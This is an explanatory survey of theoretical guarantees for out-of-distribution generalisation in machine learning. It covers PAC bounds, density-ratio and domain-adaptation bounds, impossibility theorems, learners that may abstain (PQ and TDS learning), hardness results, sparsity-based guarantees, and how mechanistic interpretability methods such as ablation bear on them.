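# Mechanistic interpretability and theoretical guarantees on out-of-distribution generalisation

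## What a generalisation guarantee says, and what a change of distribution does to it

In machine learning, generalisation is a model's performance on data it was not trained on. Since the 1980s, learning theorists have proved guarantees that, with enough training examples, a rule that fits them will very probably make few mistakes on new examples of the same kind. In use, models are often given data of a different kind. For example, a hospital may buy scanners from a new manufacturer, or people may ask a chatbot questions that nobody was asking when its developers collected the training text. Researchers call good performance on such data out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation, and the classical guarantees do not cover it.

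Most of the models in question are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, that training adjusts step by step. Training produces an algorithm that nobody has written down, and mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find it by studying the trained network's weights and internal signals. The hope for generalisation guarantees is that someone who knows what a network computes would not have to assume that new data will resemble the training data.

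### The guarantee for familiar data

Learning theory treats examples as random draws. Each example pairs an input x (an email, say) with a label y ("spam" or "not spam"). The source distribution, P, is the probability distribution from which the training examples come. The target distribution, Q, is the one on which people use or judge the trained network. A rule h assigns a label to every input, and its error under a distribution is the chance that it gets a fresh example wrong:

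err_P(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y] when (x, y) comes from P

err_Q(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y] when (x, y) comes from Q

Neither quantity is available during training, because P and Q are unknown. A learning algorithm can instead compute the training error, which is the fraction of training examples that h gets wrong.

Leslie Valiant introduced the standard form of guarantee in 1984. Under this guarantee, called PAC for "probably approximately correct", the learned rule's error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David explain in their 2014 textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* why both δ and ε are unavoidable. The δ is needed because a sample may by chance be very unrepresentative, and the ε is needed because even a good sample misses some details of the distribution P. The guarantee holds for every P, so it can be applied without knowing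 P.

The simplest case has a finite set H of candidate rules, at least one of which is right on every example, and an algorithm that returns any rule with zero training error. The PAC guarantee then holds once the number n of independent training examples satisfies

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where |H| is the number of rules. The proof takes four steps.

1. Call a rule bad if its error under P exceeds ε. A bad rule labels one random training example correctly with probability below 1 − ε.
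2. It labels all n examples correctly with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn).
3. H contains at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any bad rule at all fits the whole sample is at most |H| · e^(−εn).
4. Set this equal to δ and solve for n.

With about a million rules (2²⁰) and ε = δ = 0.01, ln|H| is 13.9, ln(1/δ) is 4.6, and n is about 1,850 examples. Any single bad rule has less than one chance in a hundred million of fitting that many examples, so the chance that at least one of the million does is below 1%. Because n depends on |H| only through its logarithm, squaring the number of rules to about a trillion raises n to only about 3,230.

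If no rule in H is perfect, a weaker guarantee holds. If n is at least (ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the training error and the error under P differ by at most ε for every rule in H at once. For the same values of |H|, ε and δ as before, this requires about 96,000 examples.

The proof depends on the factor 1 − ε in the first step. This factor links a rule's error to its chance of being exposed during training, and the link holds only because the error is measured on the same distribution, P, that supplies the training examples. The same step cannot bound err_Q, because a rule can be wrong on every input that Q produces and right on every input that P produces. Such a rule survives each training example with probability 1, so adding more examples does not make it less likely to survive.

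In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson says the basic theorem's most serious drawback is its assumption that training and test examples come from the same distribution. He writes that the theorem applies to a student who crams for an exam using last year's problems, but not to a physicist who predicts phenomena unlike any yet observed. Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) expresses the same point as an equation. Error on the target distribution equals error on the source distribution plus a term for the change between them, and classical theory controls only the source error.

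### Two bits that always agree

The smallest example of the problem has inputs of two bits. In training the bits always agree, so the network sees 00 with label 0 and 11 with label 1, and nothing else. Sixteen rules exist that assign a 0 or a 1 to each of the four possible inputs. Four of them have zero training error:

| Rule | 00 | 11 | 10 | 01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the first bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
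| Read the second bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output 1 only if both bits are 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 1 if either bit is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The PAC bound applies here. With sixteen rules and ε = δ = 0.01, it requires 738 examples, after which a rule that fits them very probably has error below 1% under P (in fact, zero). Under Q, the bits can differ. "Read the first bit" and "read the second bit" give opposite answers on both 10 and 01, so at least one of them is wrong on each, whatever the correct labels are. If the correct label is always the first bit, a network that reads the second has an error under Q equal to the probability that the bits differ, which can be anything from 0 to 100%.

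More source data cannot help. Suppose the correct label is the first bit in one world and the second bit in another. The two bits always agree in the source data, so training samples from the two worlds have the same distribution, however large the samples are. A training procedure therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and any label it predicts for the input 10 is right in one and wrong in the other.

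Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe a network that learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. The training data are consistent with the rule "answer correctly if that pixel is red and give the opposite answer if it is yellow". Nobody expects a real network to learn this rule, but the classical theorems cannot explain why it does not. Aaronson, Lee and Li trace the puzzle to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who asked in the 1940s why green emeralds are evidence that emeralds are green and not that they are "grue", meaning green until some future date and blue after that.

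This ambiguity occurs with real images. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a training method that produced three models that relied on different visual cues but gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data. The paper calls such a task underspecified, meaning that the training data do not show which of several predictive features to use.

Knowing how the network works does distinguish the rules. Someone who establishes that it reads the first bit can fill in its whole row of the table, including the columns for 10 and 01, which were not in the training data. A guarantee also needs the correct labels for those two inputs, which must come from whoever decides what the network is for, because inspecting the network cannot reveal them.

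Researchers sort changes of distribution by which part of the joint distribution of inputs and labels stays fixed:

- Covariate shift: the inputs change, while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) offers the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then works at night.
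- Label shift: the labels change in frequency, while the inputs that go with each label stay the same, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms do not alter.
- Concept shift: the label given the input changes, as when a firm redefines what counts as spam.

These names describe a shift but do not guarantee that it is harmless. Zhao warns against naming a shift before checking that the part supposed to stay fixed does so. That check can be difficult, as in the two-bit case, which looks like covariate shift because only the inputs change. P gives 10 and 01 probability zero, so it does not determine any label for them that could stay the same.

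### Looking inside the network

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its weights and passes on a new list. The numbers the network produces for a particular input are called activations. Most current language models are transformers, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a set of components around a shared channel, the residual stream. The stream holds one list of numbers for each word or word fragment in the text, and every component reads from it and adds its output back. Attention components move information between positions in the text, for instance from a name to a later pronoun. Multi-layer perceptrons (also known as feed-forward modules), the other main type of component, transform the information at each position separately. Because the outputs are added together, a researcher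 can ask what each component contributed.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares mechanistic interpretability to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Much of the work is finding circuits, which are parts of the network, usually small, that are causally responsible for a particular behaviour. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for finding them, adds that the rest of the network should be largely irrelevant to that behaviour.

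The main test of such a claim is ablation, which means replacing a component's output and checking whether the behaviour changes. The replacement may be zero, the component's average output over a dataset, or its output on a different input. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) give an example of the last kind in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, using a network that classifies sounds. They ran it on a recording of a vacuum cleaner and saved the activations, then ran it on a recording of rain and overwrote the output of the first feed-forward module with the saved version. The network's score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and its answer changed from rain to vacuum cleaner. Overwriting only the second or only the third module's output also reversed the answer.

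The same operation would show which rule the network follows in the two-bit case. Suppose one component carries the first bit and another carries the second. We run the network on 00, but replace the first component's output with its value from a run on 11. From then on, the network is in the state that the input 10 would produce, although both runs used inputs from the source distribution. If the answer changes to 1, the first bit affects it. Repeating this with the second component identifies the rule, because each of the four rules in the table gives a different pair of results.

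With two bits, it would be easier to feed the network the input 10 and look at its output. The method is useful when nobody has listed which cues coincided in training, or when there are too many inputs to try. It assumes that each bit passes through its own component and no other, which is hard to establish in a large network.

One weakness of ablation is that it can itself take a network out of distribution. Setting a component's output to zero can put the network into a state that no input produces, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works. Replacing the output with one from another input of the same task avoids this, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes, but requires suitable pairs of inputs. *CircuitKIT* reports that the choice between zeroing and replacement can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits. Zhao points out that a successful replacement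 shows that a component is relevant on the inputs tested, not that it is the only cause.

So a circuit may itself be specific to the source distribution. Cirillo and colleagues go further, listing poor performance under distribution shift as a limitation of mechanistic methods. Barez and colleagues count guarantees beyond the tested inputs among the purposes that most need mechanistic analysis, but they also report that its explanations are often incomplete.

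### What a guarantee can be about

A PAC guarantee concerns a training procedure. Its probability ranges over possible training samples, and it covers whatever rule the procedure produces, without reference to any particular network's weights. A guarantee about one trained network takes its weights as fixed. The easiest to obtain comes from testing on fresh examples. Setting |H| = 1 in the bound gives 461, so a network that labels 461 fresh examples without a mistake has, with 99% confidence, an error of at most 1% under the distribution that supplied them. A proof derived from the network's weights needs no sample. For the two-bit network, a theorem about the procedure would have to show that training favours the first bit. Inspecting the network would show which bit it reads, but not what the next training run will produce.

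Error is an average, so a network can have low error and still be wrong on every input of some rare kind. Suppose the correct label is the first bit of the input, the network outputs the second bit, and the two bits differ on one in a thousand inputs under Q. The network's error is 0.1%, which is within a 1% guarantee, but it is wrong whenever the bits differ. That may be acceptable in a spam filter, but it is less acceptable where one failure is a disaster or where an adversary can search for the bad inputs. A worst-case claim covers every input in a stated set, so this network would fail it if the set included any input where the bits differ.

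A guarantee can also cover the worst case over distributions. Zhao defines OOD risk as the largest error over a family of possible target distributions, so the strength of the guarantee depends on which distributions the family includes. If it includes every distribution over the inputs, the guarantee is as demanding as one for the worst single input, because one of those distributions puts all its probability on that input. A narrow family may leave out the change that actually happens.

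Target distributions also differ in whether anyone can write them down. If Q gives all four two-bit inputs equal probability and the correct label is the first bit, counting shows that the rule "read the second bit" has an error of exactly one half. Larger networks may require proofs or estimates instead of counting, but the error is still well defined. In contrast, nobody can write down the distribution of next year's emails. A guarantee for an unknown target has to cover a whole family of distributions, assume some relation between P and Q, or use inputs collected from the target, as in learning frameworks that let a classifier reject inputs on which its predictions may be unreliable.

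## Theorems on learning when the test distribution differs

Learning theorists have extended the PAC guarantee to new target distributions either by assuming a relation between P and Q or by letting the learner abstain when the target data look unlike the training data.

### Bounding how much more often an input appears

The simplest assumption concerns the density ratio Q(x)/P(x), which is how many times more likely an input x is under the target distribution than under the source distribution. Suppose that each input keeps its correct label (covariate shift) and that the ratio never exceeds some number w. Then every rule h satisfies

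err_Q(h) ≤ w · err_P(h)

The proof is that each input h gets wrong adds Q(x) to the target error and P(x) to the source error, and Q(x) is at most w · P(x).

For example, suppose night scenes make up 1% of a vision system's training photographs and 50% of the photographs it processes in use, while night scenes look the same in both sets, as do day scenes. The ratio is 50 for night scenes and about one half for day scenes, so w = 50, and a source error of 0.1% guarantees a target error of at most 5%. The target error reaches 5% if all the mistakes are on night scenes.

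If the target distribution produces an input that the source distribution never does, the ratio for that input is infinite and the theorem gives no bound. This happens with the two bits that always agree in training. A finite ratio can also be too large to be useful. If an input has 100 independent parts, and each takes a value that is 1.1 times as likely under Q as under P, the ratio for the whole input is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. A source error of 0.01% then gives a bound of 138%, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

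### The domain-adaptation bound

The density ratio compares P and Q on every input, although only some differences matter to the rules a learner might choose. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that compares the distributions only through a set H of candidate rules:

err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + D + λ

D is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in H, between how often the two rules disagree under P and how often they disagree under Q. In the paper, D appears as half of a divergence that ranges from 0 to 2. The term λ is the smallest total error, err_P(h*) + err_Q(h*), that any single rule h* in H achieves, so it is large when no rule does well on both distributions.

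The proof compares h with this best joint rule h*.

1. If h is wrong on a target input, then either h* is wrong there too or h and h* disagree. So err_Q(h) is at most err_Q(h*) plus the frequency with which h and h* disagree under Q.
2. By the definition of D, they disagree under Q at most D more often than under P.
3. Under P, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so at most err_P(h) + err_P(h*) of the time.
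4. Adding these up gives err_P(h) + D + λ.

Suppose a spam filter gives each message a score, and H contains the rule "spam if the score is above t" for every threshold t. Source scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and target scores evenly from 0.1 to 1.1. Two rules disagree on the scores between their thresholds, so D is the largest difference between the shares of source and target scores in any one interval. The interval from 0 to 0.1 contains 10% of the source scores and no target scores, and no interval has a larger difference, so D = 0.1.

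Suppose messages scoring above 0.5 are spam for everyone, and training sets the threshold at 0.52. The source error is 0.02 and λ is 0, so the bound is 0.12, while the true target error is 0.02. Suppose instead that the new users regard only messages above 0.6 as spam. Any threshold between 0.5 and 0.6 then has source and target errors that sum to 0.1, so λ is 0.1, the bound is 0.22, and the true target error is 0.08. The labelled source messages and the unlabelled target messages are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can show whether λ is 0 or 0.1. Finding out requires target labels, and someone who had enough of them could measure the target error directly.

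D can be estimated without labels, by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, but the estimate needs a lot of data. With m unlabelled examples from each distribution, the theorem adds a sampling term of

4 · √((2v · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

The VC dimension of H, written v, is the size of the largest set of inputs that rules in H can label in every possible way. For the spam thresholds, v is 1. With δ = 0.01, using ten thousand examples from each distribution still adds 0.20 to the bound, and using a million from each adds 0.02.

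Mishra and Liu (2025) say in *ODD* that such bounds are often vacuous in practice. In their own estimates from unlabelled target data, they avoid λ by assuming that the same labelling is correct on both distributions.

Another response is to train a network so that its internal features have the same distribution on source and target data, which makes D small. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues constructed a counterexample showing that matching the feature distributions and keeping the source error small do not guarantee a small target error. For example, if the features place the target's spam exactly where the source's legitimate mail lies, and the target's legitimate mail where the source's spam lies, then D and the source error can both be zero while every target message gets the wrong label, and λ accounts for all of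 the error.

### What no learner can do

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that both a small D and a small λ are necessary for any learner whose only data are labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples, so a tighter bound could not remove either condition.

In a construction similar to theirs, 1,000 points are numbered along a line. The source distribution produces only odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the target distribution produces only even-numbered ones. H again consists of threshold rules. Any interval contains almost the same share of the odd points as of the even points, so D is at most 0.002. Covariate shift holds automatically because no point belongs to both distributions. λ is 0 if the even points all have label 0, and nearly 1 if they all have label 1. As in the two-bit example, the data are the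 same in both cases, so in one of them the learner is wrong at least half the time.

The general theorem is that, for any learner and any sample sizes, there is a labelling that satisfies covariate shift, with D arbitrarily small, for which the learner's target error is at least one half with probability at least one half. A companion theorem gives the same result when λ is small and D is not. Neither theorem needs a computational assumption, so unlimited computing time would not help. Giving each even point a tiny probability under the source distribution makes the density ratio finite, but this does not help either, because the learner still almost never sees those points.

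The same paper examines reweighting, a popular method that gives more weight to source examples resembling the target data. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.85 and 0.95 and label 1 elsewhere, and target inputs lie between 0.95 and 1 and also have label 1. Among rules of the form "1 below t, 0 above", the one with t = 0.85 fits the source data best and is wrong on every target input. Reweighting removes all of these errors. But the learner would have the same data if the target labels were 0, and then the unweighted rule would be perfect and the reweighted one always wrong.

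Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, showed that the total number of examples required can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under strong assumptions such as a small hypothesis class H that contains a perfect rule for the target. Most of those examples can be unlabelled target data, which is cheaper to collect than labelled data.

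### Refusing single inputs

A learner that may abstain escapes the impossibility theorems, because it does not have to guess the labels of the even points. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, defined PQ learning on this basis. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled examples from Q, and it outputs a rule h together with a set S of inputs on which it is willing to answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, two conditions must hold:

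- Accuracy: an input drawn from Q is both accepted and misclassified with probability at most ε.
- Few refusals: an input drawn from P is refused with probability at most ε.

(The original definition bounds the sum of the two probabilities by ε, which makes little difference.) P and Q can be any distributions, provided the correct rule f is in H and is the same for both.

The guarantee limits refusals on P, even though people will use the system on Q, because no limit on Q is possible in general. If the target distribution shares no inputs with the source, the learner may have to refuse every target input. In the two-bit example, a PQ learner would answer on 00 and 11 and refuse 10 and 01. The density ratio does give a limit for some target inputs. Among those that are at most Λ times as likely under Q as under P, the learner refuses at most Λ times the share that it refuses under P.

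The unlabelled target data are necessary too. Without them, a target distribution could concentrate on any single mistake the learner makes, as when a spammer finds one image that gets past a filter and sends it thousands of times.

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. Train a rule h that makes no mistakes on the labelled source examples.
2. Search H for a rule c that agrees with h on all the source examples but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the target examples, counting only those not yet refused.
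3. Refuse every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2.
4. Stop when no such c exists.

This works because the correct rule f belongs to H and agrees with h on the source examples. If h were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the target examples, f would qualify as c in step 2, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the target examples, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Rejectron also never refuses a source example it has seen, so it is unlikely to refuse many new source examples.

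With n examples from each distribution, the refusal rate on P is at most ε* and the error on Q at most 2ε*, where

ε* = √(8v · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n

For v = 10, a million examples and δ = 0.01, this gives at most 3.4% refusals and 6.8% errors. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that the dependence on √(v/n) is unavoidable for some sets of rules, so halving the error takes about four times as many examples, compared with about twice as many in ordinary learning when H contains a perfect rule.

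The guarantee measures error as the share of all target inputs that the learner accepts and gets wrong, so a learner with ε = 1% that accepts only 2% of inputs may be wrong on half of the answers it gives. The learner may also refuse inputs from some people more often than others. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning where the training data under-represent a group, for instance in classifying faces, and recommend collecting more diverse data instead.

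The search in step 2 is also a serious obstacle. It requires an algorithm that finds the rule in H with the fewest errors on arbitrarily labelled data, a task known as agnostic learning. This is believed to be hard even for halfspaces, which are rules that add up the inputs with weights and answer yes if the sum passes a threshold. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, showed that something weaker is enough. They proved PQ learning equivalent to reliable learning, in which a learner must make almost no false positives and catch nearly as many true positives as the best rule in H that makes none. (It must also be able to do the same with the two labels exchanged.)

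Kalai and Kanade give one example where PQ learning is easy. A parity rule outputs 1 if an odd number of certain bits are 1, and the learner is not told which bits count. From the labels of several inputs, the learner can deduce the label of any input formed by adding those inputs bit by bit, even if the source distribution never produces it. The learner answers on all such inputs and refuses the rest. This OOD guarantee comes entirely from knowing that the correct rule is a parity.

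### Refusing a whole test set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, asked for less. Their learner receives the same data as a PQ learner, but either accepts the whole target set and outputs a rule h, or rejects the whole set. In this model, TDS learning, two conditions must each hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Soundness: if the learner accepts, err_Q(h) ≤ ε.
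- Completeness: if Q and P produce the same distribution of inputs, the learner accepts.

Without completeness, a learner could satisfy the definition by rejecting everything. But completeness is a weak condition, because it allows the learner to reject after any change in the distribution, even a harmless one.

The purpose of TDS learning was to obtain fast algorithms. All known methods of computing D take exponential time, even for halfspaces and decision trees, but a TDS learner can run a faster test. One algorithm averages low-degree products of the input coordinates (x₁, x₁x₂ and so on) over the source data and over the target data, and rejects if any average differs noticeably between the two. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the source labels and outputs the polynomial's sign. This works for functions that lie between two low-degree polynomials that are close together on average.

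Algorithms for testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning) assume nothing about the test distribution Q, but they need the training distribution P to be known and well-behaved, such as a Gaussian or uniformly random bits. Even then, some classes of functions are much harder to learn in this setting than in ordinary learning. For convex sets under a Gaussian, and for monotone functions on d random bits, ordinary learning takes roughly 2^√d time for a fixed error. Klivans and colleagues proved that TDS learning of these classes takes at least 2^(cd) time for some constant c > 0.

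### Why both kinds of refusal are equally hard

A PQ learner is easy to convert into a TDS learner by running it on the target data and rejecting the whole set if it refuses too many inputs. The reverse looks much harder, because a single verdict on the set does not show which inputs are unfamiliar. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, May 2026) proves that the reverse conversion can be done efficiently when the TDS learner works for every source distribution.

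Suppose the TDS learner uses m target inputs. If it nearly always accepts, its rule is already accurate on Q and no inputs need to be refused. Otherwise, it rejects with probability at least 2% when the inputs come from Q. By completeness, it rejects with probability at most 1% when they come from P, so its verdict gives some information about which distribution produced the inputs. The proof uses that information to decide whether to refuse each individual input.

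1. Give the learner m inputs from P, then replace them with inputs from Q one at a time. The chance of acceptance falls between the first run and the last, so at least one replacement must account for 1/m of the fall or more.
2. Fix the other m − 1 inputs at that point and leave one place open. The learner has become a test of a single input, and it accepts source inputs slightly more often than target inputs. This is a weak distinguisher. With m = 1,000 its advantage may be only around one in a million.
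3. Combine many weak distinguishers into a strong one, a process called boosting.

Ordinary boosting fails at the third step. Boosting repeatedly reweights the examples, and the TDS learner may accept a reweighted pair of distributions. The learner then returns a rule that is accurate on the reweighted target but perhaps not on Q, and it supplies no further distinguisher.

The algorithm routes inputs through a branching program, a layered network of decision points. At each point, it runs the TDS learner on the source and target inputs that arrive there. If the learner accepts, its rule is accurate on the target inputs in that region, and the algorithm uses it for them. If the learner rejects, the algorithm extracts a weak distinguisher, which sends source-like inputs one way and target-like inputs the other. The algorithm can safely refuse all inputs in a region that almost no source inputs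 reach, and it can give any answer in a region that almost no target inputs reach. By the last layer, nearly all the remaining source and target inputs have separated, and both the refusals on P and the errors on Q are at most a constant times ε.

The number of layers grows as m² · ln(1/ε), so a learner that uses 1,000 inputs leads to millions of layers. The theorem is mainly useful for transferring hardness results from one model to the other.

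### Which of the negative results are proved

Kalai and Kanade had already shown that PQ learning is probably hard for conjunctions, which are rules such as "A and not B and C". A DNF joins several conjunctions with "or". If an unknown DNF has s conjunctions, none of them gives a false positive, and at least one catches at least 1/s of the positives. A reliable learner for conjunctions must therefore find a rule that does about as well. This rule is slightly better than guessing, and boosting turns it into an accurate rule for the whole DNF. An efficient PQ learner for conjunctions would therefore give an efficient PAC learner for DNFs, which researchers have sought without success since Valiant's 1984 paper.

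The equivalence implies that TDS learning of conjunctions is just as hard. Conjunctions are halfspaces with a margin (no input lies very close to the boundary), so a margin does not make TDS learning of halfspaces easy. Klivans and colleagues conclude that TDS learning of general halfspaces with error ε is at least as hard as PAC learning an intersection of about 1/ε halfspaces.

These results are conditional, and the conditions differ:

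| Negative result | What it assumes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Domain adaptation needs both a small D and a small λ | Nothing | Proved |
| PQ learning can need on the order of v/ε² labelled examples | Nothing | Proved |
| TDS learning of convex sets and monotone functions takes exponential time | Nothing | Proved |
| PQ and TDS learning of conjunctions is hard | DNFs are hard to learn | Open |
| PQ and TDS learning of halfspaces is hard | Intersections of halfspaces are hard to learn | Open |
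| Agnostic learning of halfspaces is hard | Certain lattice problems are hard | Open |

The belief that DNFs are hard to learn has some support beyond the long search for an efficient learner. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz showed in 2016 that such a learner could certify that a large random set of logical constraints (a random k-SAT formula) has no solution, which they assumed no polynomial-time algorithm can do. A subexponential-time algorithm for satisfiability would not contradict this assumption. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie (A survey on Quantum learning for Classical concepts)* (2026) still presents their result as the evidence for hardness, and *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) builds on a stronger version of the assumption. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) derives the hardness of DNFs from a different assumption, that local pseudorandom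 generators exist. These stretch a short random string into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can tell from random, with each output bit depending on only a few input bits.

Learning intersections of halfspaces takes more than polynomial time under cryptographic assumptions if the number of halfspaces grows polynomially with the dimension d. Klivans and colleagues cite Tiegel's *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (2024) for this result. Tiegel's earlier paper, *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (2022), covers agnostic learning and assumes that it is hard to find short vectors in a high-dimensional grid of points. An attack that works only on grids with extra algebraic structure would not refute that assumption. *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (2026) cites a lower bound of about 2^√d for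 intersections of √d halfspaces. This bound needs no unproved assumption, but it applies only to algorithms that use averages over the data and never look at individual examples.

The case for hardness has weakened for small numbers of halfspaces. Alman and Patel (2026), in *Learning Functions of Halfspaces*, gave the first algorithm that learns even an intersection of two halfspaces in time 2^o(d). Its running time is still far from polynomial, since the exponent is √d times a power of log d.

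### Two ways round the hardness

Klivans and colleagues found that halfspaces become tractable if the learner can make membership queries before it sees the target data. A membership query returns the correct label of any input the learner chooses. The algorithm draws random points from a Gaussian, queries their labels (+1 or −1), multiplies each point by its label and averages the results. This gives a vector approximately perpendicular to the boundary. The learner then answers only on inputs far enough from the estimated boundary that the estimation error doesn't affect the answer.

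If most source inputs lie close to the boundary, the algorithm first changes coordinates so that a reasonable share of them lie farther away. It learns to label those, sets them aside and repeats this on the rest. After at most about 4d · ln(2/ε) rounds, it has covered nearly all the source data. With high probability, every answer it gives is correct, whatever the target distribution is.

This guarantee is very strong, but the queries are hard to answer. Someone must correctly label random points that may resemble no real input, and a doctor cannot say whether random pixels show a tumour. The learner also cannot simply restrict its queries to nearby points, because earlier work had proved exponential lower bounds for learners with this always-correct guarantee that may query only inside a ball of limited radius.

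Alternatively, one can assume more about P. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives a PQ learner for source distributions such as Gaussians and uniformly random bits. The learner first fits a rule to the labelled source data. Among the inputs to which the rule gives one particular label, it then searches for a low-degree polynomial whose average is much larger on the target data than on the source data. Inputs where this polynomial is large are common in the target and rare in the source, so the learner refuses them. It repeats the search until no such polynomial remains. Then a small source error implies a small error on the accepted target inputs.

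For DNFs with s conjunctions on d uniformly random bits, the running time is d^O(log² s), compared with an exponent of about √s for the previous best PQ algorithm. This is nearly as fast as ordinary PAC learning of the same functions, so under a convenient source distribution, letting the learner refuse to predict requires little extra computation.

The method also works when no rule in H matches the correct labelling exactly, but λ then reappears in the error bound. The bound's first term is the best joint rule's target error. Its second term is the sum of that rule's source error and the lowest source error in H, divided by the permitted refusal rate. If both source errors are 0.1% and the learner may refuse 5% of source inputs, the second term is already 4%. The first term cannot be measured without target labels.

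### From halfspaces to deep networks

A single artificial neuron with a yes-or-no output computes a halfspace. DNFs and intersections of halfspaces correspond to small two-layer networks. The filtering algorithm also covers logical circuits with a fixed number of layers, but its running time rises steeply with each additional layer. A modern language model has dozens of layers, each combining thousands of real numbers, and its training text looks nothing like Gaussian samples or random bits.

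Some of the theorems, including Rejectron's guarantee, apply to any H with a finite VC dimension, so H could be the set of all functions a given network can compute. But for standard networks the VC dimension grows with the number of weights. Even with a VC dimension of only one million, Rejectron's formula requires about 83 billion labelled examples to guarantee at most 5% refusals and 10% errors, and each round would need a search for the best possible setting of the weights.

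A larger H contains more rules that fit the source data but disagree elsewhere, so a PQ learner has to refuse more inputs. More data would not remove this deeper difficulty. If H contains every possible function, then for any unseen input, some rule fits the source examples but disagrees with h on that input, so the learner can safely answer only on inputs it has already seen. The parity learner can answer on new inputs because its H is so restricted that known labels determine others. For images or language, nobody knows a comparably small H that contains the correct rule, and attempts to justify one mostly start from assumptions about what causes the labels or how a task is composed of simpler parts.

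## Theorems that assume causal, compositional or algorithmic structure

If the correct label depends on only a few of an input's features, a change in the others does no harm as long as the learned rule ignores them too. Theorems that assume this kind of structure can cover target inputs that the source distribution never produces. They make assumptions about both the task and the learned rule, and inspecting a trained network can check only those about the rule.

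### Rules that read few features

Aaronson and colleagues replace PAC learning's same-distribution assumption with a weaker one. In their main theorem, the correct rule f and the learner's candidate rules each use at most k features. Given enough examples from the source distribution P, with high probability every candidate rule h that fits them all has error at most ε under every target distribution that agrees with P on all the features that f or h uses. The other features may change in any way.

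The proof is short. Whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features in A, which have the same joint distribution under P and Q. So h has the same error rate under both, and the ordinary PAC bound limits that rate.

The learner does not need to know in advance which features matter, and finding out takes relatively few examples. Suppose the features are bits and k is 2. With a thousand features there are at most eight million candidate rules, and for ε = δ = 0.01 the PAC bound for a finite set of rules requires about 2,050 examples. With a million features it requires about 3,430.

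The set A has to include every feature that h or f depends on. Otherwise, the rule that swaps cats and dogs when the top-left pixel is yellow would be a counterexample. That rule depends on one more feature than the correct rule, so a limit k equal to the number of features the correct rule depends on excludes it. This limit also excludes "grue", which depends on the date as well as the kind of stone.

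Sparsity does not help with the two bits that always agree, because "read the first bit" and "read the second bit" each use only one feature, so both remain candidates. If f reads the first bit and h reads the second, A contains both bits, and the theorem gives no guarantee once they can differ. Comparing the distribution of each feature separately would not reveal the problem, because each bit can be 1 half the time under both distributions.

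The two distributions can differ on A, provided that any event involving only A with probability at least ε under Q has at least r times that probability under P. The learner then needs roughly 1/r times as many examples. In the earlier example of 100 independent parts with a ratio of 1.1 each, the ratio is 1.46 for a set A of four parts, compared with about 13,800 for the whole input. If no candidate rule is perfect, the error bound becomes (opt + λ)/r + ε, where opt is the lowest source error of any candidate and λ is the joint error from the domain-adaptation bound.

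Neural networks mix their input features from the first layer onwards, so Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version for rules that depend on a few directions (weighted sums of features). In this version, the number of examples required grows in proportion to the number of features rather than to its logarithm.

In a simple layered network, the output depends on the input only through the weighted sums that the first layer computes, so the weights show which input directions the network could use. But a wide first layer usually preserves nearly the whole input, so A covers nearly every direction and the theorem requires P and Q to be similar overall. Shrinking A would require a proof that the later layers ignore most directions.

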